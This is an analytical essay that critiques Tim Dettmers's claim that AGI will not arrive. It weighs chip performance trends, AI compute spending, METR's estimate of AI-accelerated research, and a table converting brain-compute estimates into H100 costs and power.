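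Together AI says Fu expects better use of hardware to bring the next order of magnitude in performance. By the Chinchilla formula, ten times the computation would cut the reducible part of the loss by about 30%. This is a substantial gain, but developers can make it only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Fu's figures therefore give good reason to doubt that scaling will end in 2027, but they do not show that it can continue for decades.

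### Chips after one year

Dettmers published his essay on 10 December 2025, so the longer of his two time limits ends in December 2027. It is too early to say the forecast has failed, but there is now a year of evidence relevant to his premises.

Chips have continued to improve. NVIDIA's Rubin moves data 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra. In MLPerf, a standard industry test, a system with 72 Rubin chips was 95% faster than one with Blackwell Ultra, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Dettmers had allowed for faster memory, but his claim that GPUs would "no longer improve meaningfully" now looks too strong.

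His account of where the gains come from is better supported. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022. Blackwell Ultra does about 2.5 times as many, but it has two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so each piece does only about 1.3 times as many. The gain looks much larger if the number format changes too. SemiAnalysis lists 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second for Blackwell Ultra, nearly seven times the H100's rate with 8-bit numbers.

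Performance per dollar has also risen since 2018, at least for running large models. According to a SemiWiki forum post summarising SemiAnalysis's tests, racks of 72 Blackwell chips produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, depending on how fast each user needs a response. Much of this comes from fast links that let all 72 chips split one model among them. Dettmers would count the links as a rack-level improvement, and the 4-bit numbers as another feature that manufacturers can add only once.

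So the disagreement is about whether new features of this kind will keep appearing. Dettmers lists six in roughly seven years, and one-off gains that arrive almost yearly have much the same effect as steady progress. But some of them clearly can't continue, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit.

### More chips and better chips

The world's supply of computing power can grow even if individual chips do not improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose sales the estimate does not yet include.

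An earlier Epoch AI study found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had also grown about 2.5-fold a year. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, which means faster chips contributed about the same factor. If chips had stopped improving and operators had still added them at that rate, performance would have kept growing, but it would have doubled every 18 months instead of every nine.

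More recent figures for Google's chips show a similar pattern. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom, which produces the chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

The most relevant estimate for Dettmers's premise about data movement is Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run AI agents. Counting operations per second ignores the delays that concern him, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity grew 4.6-fold by this measure, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The world's chips became almost 1.8 times as good at running agents per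 unit of arithmetic. Data movement was the bottleneck, and manufacturers have been improving it faster than they have been adding arithmetic.

This growth can't continue indefinitely. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that each generation of chips moves two to three times as much data per second but takes just as long to begin delivering it, so fast links help less when a chip has to wait for a small piece of data.

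Money is a more immediate limit. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarterly figure amounts to about $40 billion a year, and three more years of fourfold growth would take the annual total to $2.6 trillion, which no company could plausibly pay. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

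Dettmers is therefore right that developers' costs are growing exponentially. He may well be right that scaling can continue at its present pace for only a few more years, although the reason would be financial as much as physical. Slower growth would not end progress, since developers could still spend the same large sum every year and look for better methods.

### Faster progress without faster growth in computation

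AI capabilities do not appear to have levelled off in the year after Dettmers suggested on Twitter that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The previous record was 169, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the new score as above the trend for reasoning models. Epoch AI had already found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability, though it found no acceleration on a fourth.

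The best evidence about the causes comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

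Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research.

This finding counts against a simple reading of Dettmers's premises, in which hardware determines the rate of progress. Anthropic's computation was still growing, so the finding doesn't show that progress is possible without more resources. But the same growth in computation now seems to come with faster improvement. If the field had nearly run out of ideas, as Dettmers suggests, AI assistance should not have helped this much.

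There are good reasons for caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. And an assistant that speeds up research may only be filling gaps that people had left open, and Dettmers expects no more than that even from a superintelligence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a year is a short time for testing a claim about what will never happen.

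### How much computation would a human-level system need?

Rising costs put AGI out of reach only if it needs more computation than people can afford. Dettmers's essay gives no estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which is the biggest gap in his argument.

Other people have tried to estimate the hardware needed, mostly by asking how much arithmetic would match the brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ were unlikely to be needed. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were similarly unsure, and at one point the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 3.9 × 10¹⁵ to 4.1 × 10²⁰.

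In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes considers how expensive AGI could be to run and still be useful. His example is a scenario in which AI controls a large number of robots. He writes that the scenario "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips to run in real time. With H100s, that is about 10¹⁹ operations a second per robot. This is a threshold for the scenario, not his estimate of what AGI needs.

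The table converts these figures into H100s, assuming that each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the price Erdil uses. The power figures are based on Epoch AI's estimate for a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s and uses about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100.

| Figure | Operations a second | H100s | Power | Rent per hour |
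|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.6 kW | $2 |
| Metaculus: lower quartile | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 4 | 6 kW | $8 |
| Byrnes: robot scenario fails | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 16 MW | $20,000 |
| Metaculus: upper quartile | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 410,000 | 640 MW | $820,000 |
| Carlsmith: unlikely to need more | 10²¹ | 1 million | 1.6 GW | $2 million |

Estimates of the computing power needed for a human-level system differ by a factor of a million, so they don't show whether AGI is affordable. At the lowest estimate, the system would cost less than the minimum wage in many countries. At the highest, it would need more than one of the world's largest data centres to do the work of one person. Even that is not physically impossible, since the New Carlisle data centre already provides 70% of the computing power required.

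The computation used to train a model can be compared with what a brain does in its first 30 years. At the low estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain does about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Epoch AI's list of key findings puts the largest training run then known, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as much. If the low estimate is right, developers have had enough computation for some time but lack a learning method as good as the brain's. If the brain does 10²¹ operations a second, the 30-year total is 10³⁰, or 2,000 times the computation for Grok 4. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach 10³⁰. Both calculations leave out whatever evolution contributed before birth.

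These estimates also leave out the movement of data, which is Dettmers's main point. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Suppose, for illustration, that an artificial system needed a one-byte weight for each. The weights would take up 100 TB, enough to fill the memory of about 350 Rubin chips. One or two chips might be enough for the system's arithmetic, but running all 350 would cost $700 an hour even at $2 per chip, the price of the older H100. Memory could therefore make a human-level system hundreds of times as expensive as the lowest estimate.

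### What the brain's 20 watts can show

The brain learns throughout life on about 20 watts, less power than many light bulbs use. This is strong evidence that physics allows a general intelligence that learns continually and uses very little energy.

The brain's example does not show that digital chips can match it. Current AI chips have to fetch their weights from a separate memory, a limitation known as the von Neumann bottleneck, which The MAD Podcast lists among Dettmers's main reasons for doubt. The brain avoids this because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and uses it. The bottleneck comes from how computers are designed, not from the laws of physics, so engineers might one day replace that design. The brain's example does not show how long this would take or what it would cost.

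An artificial system also doesn't need to be as efficient as a brain. If Dettmers is right, human brains stopped growing because a mother can absorb only so much energy from food during pregnancy, but that limit doesn't apply to data centres. The New Carlisle data centre uses as much power as 55 million brains. An artificial system could waste nearly all its energy and still do valuable work, as today's models do.

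### Impossible, too costly or late?

Dettmers's title claims that AGI will not happen. This could mean that AGI is impossible, would cost too much to be worth building, or will take longer than its supporters expect. His premises support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Hardware limits do not show that AGI is impossible. Proving that would require an upper limit on the computation people could ever assemble and a reason to think AGI needs more. Dettmers shows that each step takes more resources than the last, but does not say how many steps remain. His claims about ideas running out are even harder to turn into a limit, because nobody can tell how many ideas are left to discover.

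The argument that AGI would cost too much is more serious. Dettmers wants resources to be part of the definition of AGI, so he would not count a machine that could do everything but only at an absurd price. That standard is reasonable for anyone interested in the economy, but it makes his claim depend on the price of a human-level system, and the estimates above range from $2 to $2 million an hour. His argument is most persuasive for physical work, where a robot has to compete with cheap specialised machines and with people who can unload a dishwasher in two minutes. But AGI would not have to be cheaper than people at every task to transform the economy.

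His premises best support the claim that AGI will come later than expected. Forecasts that extend recent growth assume that spending can keep multiplying, which it can't do for long. If chips also improve more slowly, progress will depend increasingly on better methods. Current systems fall short of AGI even without the requirement for physical work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. However, METR's finding suggests that better methods are currently arriving faster, which could bring AGI sooner.

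Dettmers does not discuss whether models can learn after release, and most of his premises do not depend on the answer. Only his argument about cost depends heavily on continual learning, because a large model is cheap to run only when many people share the same weights. In the illustration with 350 chips, 64 users of one shared model would each pay about $11 an hour, before the cost of their separate contexts. If each user needed a system whose weights had all changed through its own experience, each would pay the full $700 an hour. Adapters or good notes would avoid most of that extra cost. A learner that needed much less data would also cut the cost of training, which is where Dettmers expects scaling to fail first.
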